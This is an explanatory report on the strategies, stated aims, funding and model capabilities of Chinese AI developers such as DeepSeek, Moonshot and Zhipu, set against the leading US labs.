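# Chinese AI developers and US labs: strategies, stated aims and measured capabilities

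## The companies and the terms of the comparison

Many Chinese companies began building large AI models in 2023, and by the end of 2026 several had models that competed with the best from the United States. These companies fall into two groups. The first is startups that exist to build general-purpose AI, most of which name artificial general intelligence (AGI) as their goal. The second is large technology firms that already had a business in shopping, social media, search, delivery or phones and now also build AI models. Both groups are usually compared with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind), and sometimes with xAI and Meta.

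In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) describes the US frontier (the most capable models publicly available at a given date) as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while in China dozens of companies produce competitive models. The eleven companies below are therefore a selection. Gul also lists Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime and Baichuan.

### The Chinese developers

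The startups:

- DeepSeek, of Hangzhou, grew out of a side project at a quantitative hedge fund, High-Flyer. The fund's co-founder Liang Wenfeng set it up as a separate company in 2023. It publishes its models, sells access to them cheaply and puts AGI research before revenue.
- Moonshot AI, which the researcher Yang Zhilin and colleagues founded in Beijing in 2023, makes the Kimi assistant and the models behind it. Its income comes from subscribers and from software developers.
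- Zhipu began as a spin-out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and sells its GLM models to businesses, public bodies and programmers. Abroad it goes by Z.ai, its international brand according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). Knowledge Atlas, a name that also turns up in the press, is the same company.
- MiniMax, of Shanghai, is slightly older than the 2023 wave, and its founder came from the computer-vision firm SenseTime. Its apps include Talkie, where people chat with invented characters. Zhao (2026), in *China and the US Are Running Different AI Races*, gives it more than 212 million users and over 70% of its revenue from outside China.
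- StepFun, also of Shanghai, dates from 2023. Its founder, Jiang Daxin, came from Microsoft. It makes models for text, sound and images, and phone and car makers build them into their products.

The large firms:

- Alibaba runs online shops and a very large cloud-computing business. Its models are called Qwen.
- ByteDance is the company behind TikTok. Its Seed division builds the models, and most people meet them through the Doubao chatbot. On 23 June 2026, as 杨 (2026), in *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布*, reported for the Chinese technology site DoNews, the Seed 2.1 models went into Doubao and on sale to developers together.
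- Tencent runs the messaging app WeChat and a large games business. A press release from Tencent in August 2026 gives the current name of its models, Tencent Hy, beside the older one, Hunyuan.
- Baidu runs China's best-known search engine. It showed its Ernie chatbot in March 2023, ahead of the other large firms.
- Meituan delivers food. It released its LongCat 2.0 model in June 2026, and Gul reports that it trained the model entirely on Chinese chips.
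- Xiaomi makes phones, household appliances and cars. Its MiMo models first came out in 2025.

The large firms also invest in the startups, so the groups are not fully separate. TMTPost's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*, a November 2026 article on what Liang is looking for, names Tencent and the battery maker CATL as lead investors in DeepSeek's second funding round.

### How a model works, and what it costs to run

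A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for computing with them. Training sets the parameters, which start as random values. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds in an enormous amount of text split into tokens, which are fragments of words. The model predicts each next token, and after every batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right tokens more likely. This takes thousands of chips weeks or months. In post-training, the developer trains the model on example answers and then on tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, while the algorithm strengthens whatever led to success (reinforcement learning). A developer can repeat post-training without repeating pre-training, so a new version number doesn't necessarily mean a newly pre-trained model. For example, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech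 Blog* describes K3.1 Pro, from October 2026, as the July model Kimi K3 with much more post-training.

Once the model is in use, its parameters stay fixed. It processes the user's text and produces an answer one token at a time, and every token takes computing power, or "compute", which comes mostly from AI chips in data centres. Training a model uses compute for a limited period, whereas serving it uses compute for as long as it has users. The same chips can do both jobs to some extent, so a company short of chips has to choose between training its next model and serving its current customers.

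Chinese developers announce parameter counts with nearly every launch, but the total is a poor guide to how much computation a model needs. Most large Chinese models use a design called mixture of experts, which splits the model into many sub-networks and runs only a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and 896 experts, of which 16 are active at a time, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and, according to Zhao, uses 37 billion of them per token, or between 5 and 6%. The total determines how much memory the model fills, while the number of active parameters is a better guide to the computation needed for each token.

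A model's weights are roughly the same thing as its parameters. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run, under a licence that can include conditions. TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) covers a typical case, in which Tencent released the weights of its flagship model so that developers could run it themselves. In practice, most people lack the hardware to run the largest models. Even when compressed to half a byte per parameter, as is common, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, so running it at a useful speed requires a rack of specialised chips. Open-weight releases normally don't include the training data.

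The alternative is to rent access through an API, a paid connection that lets a customer's software use a model on the developer's own servers, priced per million tokens. Alibaba sells its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, this way and keeps the weights closed. The price is $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). A job that reads 200,000 tokens of documents and writes a 20,000-token reply would cost 39 cents.

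Agents make those sums larger. An agent is a model set up to carry out a multi-step task with tools. It opens files, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step, perhaps hundreds of times. Each step uses additional tokens, so a low price per token helps little if the model takes twice as many steps. Some developers have begun to quote a price per finished task. Stan reports that on Alibaba's internal test of office work, the average cost of a task fell from $4.43 with the previous flagship to $1.67 with Qwen4-Max.

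### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence, which Alibaba calls artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that is far better than people at nearly all such work. No existing test would settle whether a system has reached either, and companies choose definitions that suit their purposes. OpenAI's 2018 charter ties AGI to economically valuable work. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI rather than a single threshold.

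The definition of AGI can have financial consequences. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether AGI had been achieved, which gave both companies a reason to care how it was defined. A startup raising funds has a different incentive, to describe AGI as ambitious but within reach. Two companies that both say they are building AGI may therefore not mean the same thing.

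### US controls on chips

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, and restricted sales of the machines that make them. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with US technology, which includes practically every leading design. Nvidia, the main supplier, responded with versions for China that fell just under the limits. The department tightened the limits in October 2023 to cover those versions, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20. In December 2024 the department extended the controls to the fast memory that AI chips need. The US government stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer, and in December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the stronger H200. In their first years the rules did not stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in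 data centres outside China. How much of the difference between Chinese and US models is due to chips is disputed.

### Timeline

The most recent releases came close together. The latest in this record is Zhipu's GLM-5.4, which came a week after Alibaba's flagship. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reported the release. DeepSeek (2025) keeps a dated list of its own releases. Tencent's announcement (2026) gives the launch date of its model, and Xinhua's *Alibaba unveils latest AI model with enhanced coding, reasoning capabilities* (2026) is the source for Alibaba's summer release.

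| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Researchers from Tsinghua University found Zhipu |
| October 2022 | The US introduces its controls on AI chips |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2023 | Moonshot, StepFun and DeepSeek start up; Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent bring out their first chatbots or models |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before answering |
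| January 2026 | Zhipu and MiniMax list in Hong Kong, raising $558 million and $619 million by Zhao's figures |
| 24 April 2026 | DeepSeek previews V4 |
| 17 July 2026 | Moonshot unveils Kimi K3; the weights follow by 28 July |
| 3 August 2026 | Alibaba unveils Qwen3.8-Max, per Xinhua |
| 10 September 2026 | DeepSeek releases V4.1-Flash, per DeepSeek |
| 23 October 2026 | Moonshot announces Kimi K3.1 Pro; the weights follow in early November |
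| 4 November 2026 | Tencent launches Hy4; the weights follow on 20 November |
| 16 November 2026 | Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with closed weights |
| 23 November 2026 | Zhipu gives subscribers GLM-5.4, per TechNode |

The release of R1 made the outside world pay attention. Gul recalls that DeepSeek, until then almost unknown, wiped $1 trillion off US technology stocks in early 2025. By the second half of 2026, new flagships were arriving every few weeks, so a ranking from September is little evidence of the standings in December.

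### Three kinds of evidence about a strategy

A company's aims have to be inferred from what its leaders say, where its money and staff go, and what its models can do, and this evidence can conflict.

Leaders' statements are the only direct evidence of a company's aims, but they are easy to make, and spending is harder to fake. Zhipu raised $558 million at its listing in January 2026. Eight months later it completed a financing of around $5 billion, about nine times as much. TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026) links this financing to the company's next models. Staffing can also indicate a company's aims. In August 2026 ByteDance reorganised its Seed division amid reported plans for a model of 5 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans*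 (2026). But the purpose of spending can be unclear. Zhao cites an estimate that ByteDance put $21 billion into AI infrastructure in 2025. This is capital spending, which pays for long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, and the same data centre can serve a video app or a research programme.

A company's models show what it can do, which limits how seriously to take its ambitions. They are weaker evidence of what it wants, because a good programming model is as useful to a company that sells programming subscriptions as to one pursuing AGI. The measurements also need checking, since most launch-day scores come from the company selling the model. In its announcement of K3.1 Pro, Moonshot reported that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents at a computer's command line, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. Charts that Alibaba published three weeks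 later, as Stan relays them, reverse the order, with Kimi K3.1 at 67.2 and Opus 5.5 at 59.6. The discrepancy probably comes from different test set-ups and need not mean that either company cheated.

Statements from Chinese companies can also be misread, partly because of translation. The usual Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can mean merely "general-purpose AI", so an English version may make a plan sound more or less ambitious than it is. "Open source" has a similar problem. 36Kr's *Kimi K3正式开源，3万亿模型权重全球开放* (2026) uses the Chinese term for "open source" in its headline to describe a release of weights, and rounds 2.8 trillion parameters up to 3 trillion.

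Much of what circulates about DeepSeek's plans and finances comes from leaks by unnamed people, and a claim can pass from foreign media to Chinese media and back. For example, TMTPost took its figure for the funding round, 105.5 billion yuan so far (about $15 billion), from foreign media, and an English-language writer could now cite it as a Chinese source. A leaked remark may be genuine, but the reader seldom knows what came before it or why somebody passed it on.

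Companies also make claims to investors and customers. A prospectus carries legal liability for its facts, and the Hong Kong listings oblige Zhipu and MiniMax to publish accounts, which are better than guesswork. But a prospectus is also meant to sell shares, so its claims about the future deserve less trust. Launch publicity deserves less still. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) covered that model's strong scores alongside allegations about paid influencers. Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve the most weight. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026) relayed the company's claim that its performance approached that of Anthropic's Fable model, but Moonshot conceded in its own blog post that K3 still trailed both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

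## DeepSeek: AGI research before revenue

On 20 May 2026 Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, met online with prospective investors for about four hours. A transcript that leaked in July is the fullest account of DeepSeek's strategy from anyone who runs it, though the company has not authenticated it. Momentum Works, which covers Asia's digital economy, translated part of the question-and-answer session from an unofficial recording and warns of errors. In one garbled exchange, an investor asks about matching the "MILES/office level" in coding, and Liang answers that the "office" target is fairly certain but the "MIS" one isn't. Momentum Works takes MILES and MIS for a DeepSeek training framework. More likely, the transcriber misheard the names of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Opus, and Liang meant that he expected to catch up with Opus but was unsure about Mythos.

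Even so, the transcript is probably genuine. In June, weeks before the leak, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip* (Jiang and Chen) cited a source who gave the same account of the meeting, saying Liang wanted to do anything that made models more intelligent and was interested in nothing else. After the leak, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) cited people close to the matter who said Liang was frustrated by the online reports of his comments. His frustration is easier to explain if he made the comments. Much of the transcript also matches a July 2024 interview he gave to a 36Kr publication, which the newsletter ChinaTalk translated as *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race*.

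### Why research comes first

In 2024 Liang argued that AI was in a period of technical invention and that applications would come later. In the meantime, other companies could build products on DeepSeek's models. He thought it pointless to judge AI by the business models of the internet age, and he was impatient with the Chinese habit of waiting for others to invent things and then making money from them. He saw the real gap between China and the US as one between imitation and originality, rather than the year or two that people usually cited.

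By 2026 Liang's argument had become more economic. He sees no limit yet to what language models gain from greater scale. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an August 2026 analysis of the leaked minutes, he thinks research is the better use of money while models keep improving, because a stronger model can wipe out the advantage of products that a rival built around a weaker one. Products would be easy to build once DeepSeek had general intelligence. This is why he stayed calm when R1 brought a rush of consumers in 2025. He compared that traffic to small sesame seeds beside the opportunities still to come, according to 李 (2026), in *杨植麟的 Taste，梁文锋的克制*. ChinaTalk reports that DeepSeek considered closing its consumer products but kept them because the users were so loyal. Liang calls this attitude "restraint". He expects AI to create a great deal of commercial value and thinks DeepSeek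 shouldn't try to capture all of it.

That loyalty slightly weakens his case. If people stick with a chatbot that its maker barely maintains, they may also stick with Doubao or ChatGPT, and a latecomer with a better model could struggle to win them over. R1 is his best counterexample, since it won users around the world with hardly any advertising.

### From reasoning to robots

TMTPost lists six stages in the roadmap Liang gave investors: language models, step-by-step reasoning, agents, continual learning, self-iteration (models that help build the next model) and embodied intelligence, which mostly means robots. Liang does not formally define AGI. The closest he comes in the transcript is saying that it should be able to produce the next version of the model and, once it has a body, the next robot.

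DeepSeek became famous with R1 for step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Liang explained the thinking behind this in the 2024 interview. He named mathematics and code as the first of three bets, because answers there can be verified and a model can teach itself through reinforcement learning.

Much of DeepSeek's visible work in 2026 was on agents. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek’s Latest Job Postings Highlight Pivot to Agentic AI* (2026) counted 17 new openings in March, several of them for agent specialists. In August the company released Harness, open-source software for running agents. A September paper describes DSec, the platform DeepSeek uses to train and test them. Each agent runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment where its mistakes do no harm. DSec provides about 3 million sandboxes a day and has run more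 than 380,000 at once, according to a summary in 鉅亨網's *#梁文鋒 新聞*. Liang told investors that the coding agent mattered most for now and that specialised agents for finance or medicine could wait.

Nobody has reached the next stage, continual learning, in which experience would change a model lastingly, as it does an employee. A model's parameters are fixed while it is in use, so it doesn't retain what it works out on the job. An agent that spends Monday learning how a company's software fits together starts Tuesday from scratch, unless someone has saved its notes and feeds them back in. The obvious method is to keep training the model on each day's work, but that tends to damage what it already knew. Liang said that DeepSeek had many promising ideas, that none worked yet, and that the eventual answer might combine several techniques.

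Liang puts this problem ahead of general intelligence because the present method is laborious. People now teach a model many of its skills by preparing examples and graded tasks, field by field, and he calls building general intelligence that way "tiring and bitter". A model that could go on learning would acquire the remaining skills far more easily, and it would speed up DeepSeek's own research as soon as it worked. By Liang's account, the search for such a method requires ideas but few chips and no full-time team, and he compares it to a lucky dip that anyone can reach into. An investor who doubts that DeepSeek will be the one to find it therefore risks little on the search itself. The later stages are riskier because they depend on a discovery that nobody can schedule. In 2024 Liang said AGI might take two, five or ten years.

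The roadmap leaves out some work that other labs consider important. DeepSeek won't pursue 3D or video generation because Liang sees them as not on the main path to AGI, 李 reports. He also calls world models irrelevant to raising intelligence. These models learn to predict how a scene will change, such as what happens to a cup when a robot arm pushes it. Image understanding is not excluded, and V4.1-Flash accepts images as input. One investor objected that life spent billions of years dealing with the physical world before humans had language, so AI would surely have to enter it too. Liang agreed that it eventually would, since people's daily needs are mostly physical, but he thinks self-improving AI should come first because it could then help solve robotics.

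DeepSeek has nevertheless moved towards robots sooner than this order suggests. TMTPost reports that it led the first funding round of Winverse AI, a startup working on robot "brains" and world models. On 1 December 2026 the business news outlet Yicai found robotics work listed in a research job on DeepSeek's careers page. The posting calls the ability to understand and change the physical world a key step toward AGI, according to Global Times' *Giving AI models bodies* (2026). These commitments are small so far. The Winverse round came to tens of millions of dollars, while DeepSeek raised more than 150 billion yuan in the same year.

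The performance of a competitor's model gives some support to Liang's decision to put AGI research before revenue. TMTPost reports that OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra succeeded 22% of the time in a simulated test of 42 robot tasks. That score is poor, but it was higher than those of all 40 public robot-control models in the comparison.

### A model for its own makers

Liang told investors that the first goal of DeepSeek's next model is to be useful to DeepSeek. He considers this the fastest route to AGI, because a model that speeds up researchers helps them build its successor sooner, and the successor speeds them up further. He said that what helps his researchers will probably help other people too, "but first it has to be good for us". He admitted that this was an odd story to tell. He expects AGI to arrive gradually, though progress may speed up as AI does more of the research.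 For now, the models help people do the research but can't do it alone.

The work that a model can't speed up limits the acceleration Liang hopes for. If half the time between two versions goes on programming and half on preparing data and waiting for training runs, even an infinitely fast programmer would only halve the interval. Liang says that high-quality data is the main gap with the US labs in post-training, and that closing it takes time. So the acceleration depends heavily on models that need less prepared data, which is another reason for his interest in continual learning.

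Putting research before revenue also has drawbacks for outside customers. Asked about hallucination, the tendency of models to state false things confidently, Liang said that better post-training could solve it but that DeepSeek treats it as a product problem and not a priority. Businesses that want to rely on the model's answers might consider it more urgent.

### How the company is run

ChinaTalk reports that management tries to limit assigned work to half of employees' time. Employees spend the other half on their own research interests, as long as compute is available. Overtime is rare, which is unusual in Chinese technology. Liang limits the workload because he thinks good ideas come from idle curiosity, and people under constant pressure have no room for it. He turns down projects for the same reason, and he told investors that DeepSeek had deliberately left many existing products unimproved.

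The 2024 interview describes much the same company. It had no hierarchy, anyone could use the training chips without approval, and management gave an idea more resources once it showed promise. Liang said multi-head latent attention began when one researcher thought of designing an alternative to the usual attention mechanism, and a team then spent months making it work. The design cuts the memory a model needs while it runs to between 5% and 13% of what the common design uses.

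Liang hires for ability and curiosity over reputation. In 2024 most of the staff were new graduates, doctoral students or people a few years out of university, and nobody on the V2 model team had returned from overseas. *DeepSeek on hiring spree* (Xu, 2026) reports that the company was still looking for newcomers when it set out to double in size in June 2026. By September it had about 300 employees and was advertising for another 150.

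Half of the core researchers were labelling data in May, preparing the examples and judgements from which a model learns. Liang said that expert labelling costs as much in China as in the United States, and that Chinese companies had taken it seriously for only about six months. He expected them to have the problem fairly well under control within a year. He blamed a lack of capital in one answer but said in another that money had little to do with it. Perhaps he meant that DeepSeek couldn't afford enough labelling before the funding round and that time would be the limit afterwards. Researchers who spend their days labelling probably have less freedom than the half-and-half rule suggests.

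### Why Liang took outside money

In 2024 Liang had no plans to raise funds. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, was financing DeepSeek, and he said the obstacle was the US ban on advanced chips. A Chinese report translated by Sinocism (2026) sums up his old principle as "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization". According to 金融界's *新股消息* (2026), two years later DeepSeek wanted money for computing, model development, and hiring and keeping staff, after ByteDance, Xiaomi and others had hired away some of its researchers. Losing researchers to richer rivals hurt DeepSeek more than it would most companies because, as Liang said in 2024, its real defence was its team and secrecy gives only temporary protection.

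Reports of DeepSeek's first funding round disagree, and some English versions are wrong by a factor of ten, an easy mistake because Chinese counts large sums in units of 100 million. Sinocism has the best-supported figures, with over 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) raised at a valuation of about $54 billion before the investment. The individual contributions listed in 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议* (2026) support the total, adding up to 50.98 billion yuan.

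The second round was under way by mid-July. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly reopens talks on a RMB50 billion second funding round* (2026) reported that DeepSeek suspended the round later that month, partly because Liang was angry about the leak, and that talks had resumed by 5 August with a target of 50 billion yuan. Demand then roughly doubled the total. Company records confirmed the new investors in November, as Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reported, but the records don't give the amount raised.

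| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Closed June 2026 | On the company register by November 2026 |
| Amount | About 51 billion yuan | About 105.5 billion yuan, according to press reports |
| Valuation before the investment | About 367.5 billion yuan | About 510 billion yuan |
| Largest contributors | Liang 20 billion, Tencent 10 billion, CATL 5 billion | Tencent and CATL about 10 billion each; China Mobile and a Citic Securities entity about 8 billion each |
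| State investors include | National AI fund, 0.98 billion | China Mobile and China Telecom |

The second-round investors hold 17.3% of DeepSeek through a joint vehicle. If everyone in the first round paid the same price per share, the outside investors in that round own roughly another 6%, which leaves more than three-quarters with Liang and the earlier owners.

### Can research still come first?

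On these numbers, investors can't outvote Liang. ChinaTalk compares him with Demis Hassabis, who sold DeepMind to Google to get resources for research, found that he no longer had the deciding vote, and resigned from Google in August 2026. Liang took outside money but kept control, and he was willing to halt a very large deal over a breach of trust.

He also told the May meeting that the government "won't give me a single cent", shortly before a state fund joined the round. The fund owns about 0.2% of the company, and even China Mobile owns only a little over 1%. Stakes this small give the state little say as a shareholder, but ChinaTalk points out that the Communist Party can pressure a company without owning any of it.

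In September Citic Securities was examining DeepSeek's books for a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, which specialises in technology firms, but the two had not signed the agreement that formally starts the preparations. An investor had already asked Liang how he would balance research against the stock market. "We want it all," he replied, although the 2024 interviewer had praised DeepSeek as the only Chinese startup to give up that ambition. He spoke of earning a few hundred million dollars from business customers in 2026, with a net profit not far off. If technical progress stopped, he thought DeepSeek could support a listed company by putting all its effort into selling API access and doing it well.

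This is a believable plan for survival because DeepSeek is small, its models are cheap to run, and it already has paying customers. But the second round valued it at about $92 billion, and even $500 million of sales would be less than a hundredth of that. If progress ended everywhere, DeepSeek would be selling much the same thing as its rivals, in a market where Liang himself expects a price war. Customers would soon leave for better models if progress ended only at DeepSeek. So API sales could keep the company alive, but they wouldn't justify what the latest investors paid. Those investors are in effect betting on the research, which suits Liang as long as they believe in it. A year or two of disappointing results would bring pressure to put products first, and a falling share price would make that pressure harder to resist.

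A more immediate strain comes from DeepSeek's own products. In October it merged Harness, its website, its app and its developer platform into a product department under Cui Tianyi, a former Jane Street engineer. Harness had 1.54 million daily users by 4 November and about 35,000 plug-ins from outside developers. Li expects this work to compete with basic research for a limited number of engineers. Users want faults fixed the same day, while research on subjects such as continual learning has no outside deadline.

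DeepSeek's research and revenue goals have mostly been compatible so far, because it specialises in designing models that need less computation, which are also cheaper to serve. For example, V4.1-Flash, released in September, has 552 billion parameters but uses only 8 billion per token when it reads and 16 billion when it writes, according to DeepSeek (2026). The company began sending requests for its older flagship, V4-Pro, to the new model until a V4.1-Pro is ready. On 17 October, DeepSeek updated V4.1-Flash to improve its coding and agent skills, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026). The next generation, V5, is due in 2027, according to press reports that TMTPost cites, and DeepSeek reportedly plans to train it on Huawei chips.

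## Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun: AGI research paid for by products

Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun also say they are building AGI, but they had no hedge fund to finance them and started selling products early. Liang objects to this because a stronger model can wipe out whatever a company has built around a weaker one. At a conference that Zhipu and Tsinghua University held in Beijing in January 2026, Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, made a point that works as a reply. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates part of the conference.

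Yao said that many business customers, especially Americans, will pay far more for the best model than for the second best. Suppose a strong model gets eight or nine of someone's ten daily tasks right, and a weaker one gets five or six. The weaker model's user can't tell in advance which tasks it will fail, so they have to check all ten and lose much of the saving. A company with such customers earns more by making its model more intelligent, which is also the point of AGI research. According to Yao, most consumers use a chatbot as a better search engine and can't feel the difference between this year's model and last year's. If he is right, products should support AGI research better at companies that sell to programmers and businesses than at companies that sell to the public.

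### Moonshot: efficient training and long context

Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, previously worked at Google and Meta. At the January conference he argued that improving token efficiency and long context would lead to better agents.

Token efficiency is how much a model learns from each token of training text. Good text is limited, and doubling token efficiency is worth about as much as doubling the supply. For Kimi K2, released in July 2025, Yang's team replaced the usual optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters after each batch, with one called Muon. Muon evens out each adjustment so that a few directions don't dominate, and Yang credits it with doubling token efficiency. But K2 has a trillion parameters, and at that size Muon made training unstable. Some attention scores, which determine how much each earlier token matters, grew large enough to threaten the run.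 The team's remedy was QK-Clip, which shrinks the weights that produce those scores whenever the scores pass a limit.

Agents need long context, the ability to take a lot of text into account at once, because everything they do adds to what they must keep track of. K2 could make two or three hundred tool calls in a row. If each call adds 2,000 tokens, 300 calls add 600,000. Full attention compares every new token with all the earlier ones, so the 600,000th token takes a hundred times as many comparisons as the 6,000th. Moonshot's alternative, Kimi Delta Attention, keeps a running summary of fixed size and corrects it as each token arrives, so the computation per token stays constant. Yang reported that a test design built on it ran six to ten times faster than full attention and did better on long tasks.

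A fixed-size summary loses some detail, so Kimi K3 uses the new method in three of every four layers and full attention in the fourth, as a diagram from Moonshot AI shows. The full-attention layers use a version of DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a study that estimates model sizes from factual knowledge, lists K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7 Code, the models between K2 and K3, at one trillion parameters each. Moonshot increased this to 2.8 trillion with K3 in July 2026. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), K3 uses 104 billion of its parameters for each token. Moonshot says its new design and training methods make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into intelligence. It also says that late in development an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on speeding up kernels, the small programs that run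 on AI chips. Liang wants this kind of help from DeepSeek's next model, though success at speeding up kernels is unusually easy to measure.

The October update, K3.1 Pro, fits Yang's emphasis on agents. In independent tests that Franzen reports, it improved greatly at multi-step computer tasks but only slightly at difficult academic questions.

In his talk, Yang quoted a conversation with Kimi as his reason for building AGI. The argument was that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation, and that fear must not stop progress. This assumes that people couldn't get as far without AGI. Even if that is true, it is a reason for somebody to build AGI eventually, which is weaker than a reason for Moonshot to build it soon.

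He also said that future models will need more "taste", because tokens from different models, unlike electricity from different suppliers, aren't interchangeable. Moonshot would benefit commercially if this were true, since buyers of interchangeable goods choose the cheapest. K3 launched at $15 per million output tokens. Gordon (2026), in *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*, gives $4.40 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and about $0.87 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Three months after K3's launch, Moonshot priced the better K3.1 Pro a third lower, at $10, so taste seems to offer only limited protection against cheaper rivals.

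### Moonshot's customers and investors

Moonshot first tried to win over the general public but failed. Kimi's monthly users fell from 36 million in November 2024 to 9.67 million in September 2025, according to the digest of Caixin's *China’s AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025), while ByteDance's Doubao grew to 172 million by December. Moonshot responded by putting 80% of its effort into basic model research. K2 and its successors then attracted software developers, including foreign ones. Gordon reports that the American coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi and that the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi for "lower-level work" in programming.

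*China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) reports that Moonshot's annual recurring revenue rose from $200 million in April 2026 to $300 million in June. This measure projects current subscriptions and contracts over a full year, so Moonshot had not yet received that much. Still, the growth came after Kimi's audience collapsed and before K3, which supports Yao's distinction between consumers and professional users.

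Investors have supplied much more than customers. Moonshot raised over $2 billion in May from backers including Meituan and China Mobile, by the account in China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). In July it raised another $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion, or about 117 times its recurring revenue. (The larger figure in the headline of *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) is in Singapore dollars.)

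In early September the Chinese outlet LatePost reported that Moonshot had filed confidentially to list in Hong Kong. The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* explains that Moonshot first had to unwind its overseas holding company. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026) attributes the idea of also listing in Shanghai to Moonshot's need for cash and the long queue of companies waiting to list in Hong Kong. Demand for K3 also strained Moonshot's supply of compute. The company was reportedly discussing revenue-sharing deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which would host the model on their own chips.

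### Zhipu: what models still lack

Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, approaches AGI by asking what people can do that models can't. In January he named several such abilities:

- Joined senses. A person combines sight, sound and touch into one perception, and Tang wants a model to do the same. He thinks this would let AI carry out long tasks on phones and computers, and so do a whole job where it now does pieces of one.
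- Memory. People have short-term, working and long-term memory, and Tang adds a fourth level, humanity's written record. Anything a person knows but never records is eventually lost. He wants models to have all four levels.
- Continual learning, which Liang also considers essential.
- Self-reflection. Models can already criticise their own answers to some extent. Tang would like them to explain why they produced an answer and what their goals are. He is "somewhat supportive" of the idea that they could become self-aware, and said that other experts oppose it.

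Tang expected more scaling to bring further gains, but warned that without new ideas a company might spend one or two billion and get very little for it. He was "very confident" that 2026 would bring a major new approach, perhaps in memory or continual learning. In July, Zhipu was still planning to develop a memory system that lets a model learn as it works. It had made more progress on perception by November, when GLM-5.4 came with vision.

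Zhipu's most successful technical decision was to move resources into coding and reasoning after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Tang had concluded that there was little left to explore in chatbots, 36Kr reports. GLM-4.5, released on 28 July 2025, combined coding and reasoning with agent skills in one model. Programming needs all three, because fixing a bug means working out the cause, writing the fix, running the tests and responding to the results.

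Users soon found the limits of GLM-4.5 when they asked it to build a working version of the game *Plants vs. Zombies* from a single prompt and got a result full of bugs. To train the next versions, Zhipu collected many programming environments that could run a model's code and check the outcome automatically, and used the results for reinforcement learning. The product helped the research because users found a kind of failure that Zhipu's own tests had missed.

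### Zhipu's customers

Zhipu's prospectus describes a business that sells models and related infrastructure to enterprises and governments (Cheng, 2026, *AI prowess redefining business niches*). Only 11.6% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 came from abroad, mostly from Southeast Asia. In 2025 as a whole, about 74% of revenue came from models that ran on customers' own systems. A bank or ministry that can't send its data outside will pay for this, but each installation takes engineers' time, so revenue grows more slowly than it can for a model that anyone can rent over the internet.

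Revenue has been shifting towards programmers. By March 2026 Zhipu's API platform had annual recurring revenue of 1.7 billion yuan, sixty times the figure a year earlier. That is more than twice the company's total revenue for 2025, which Gordon puts at $106 million.

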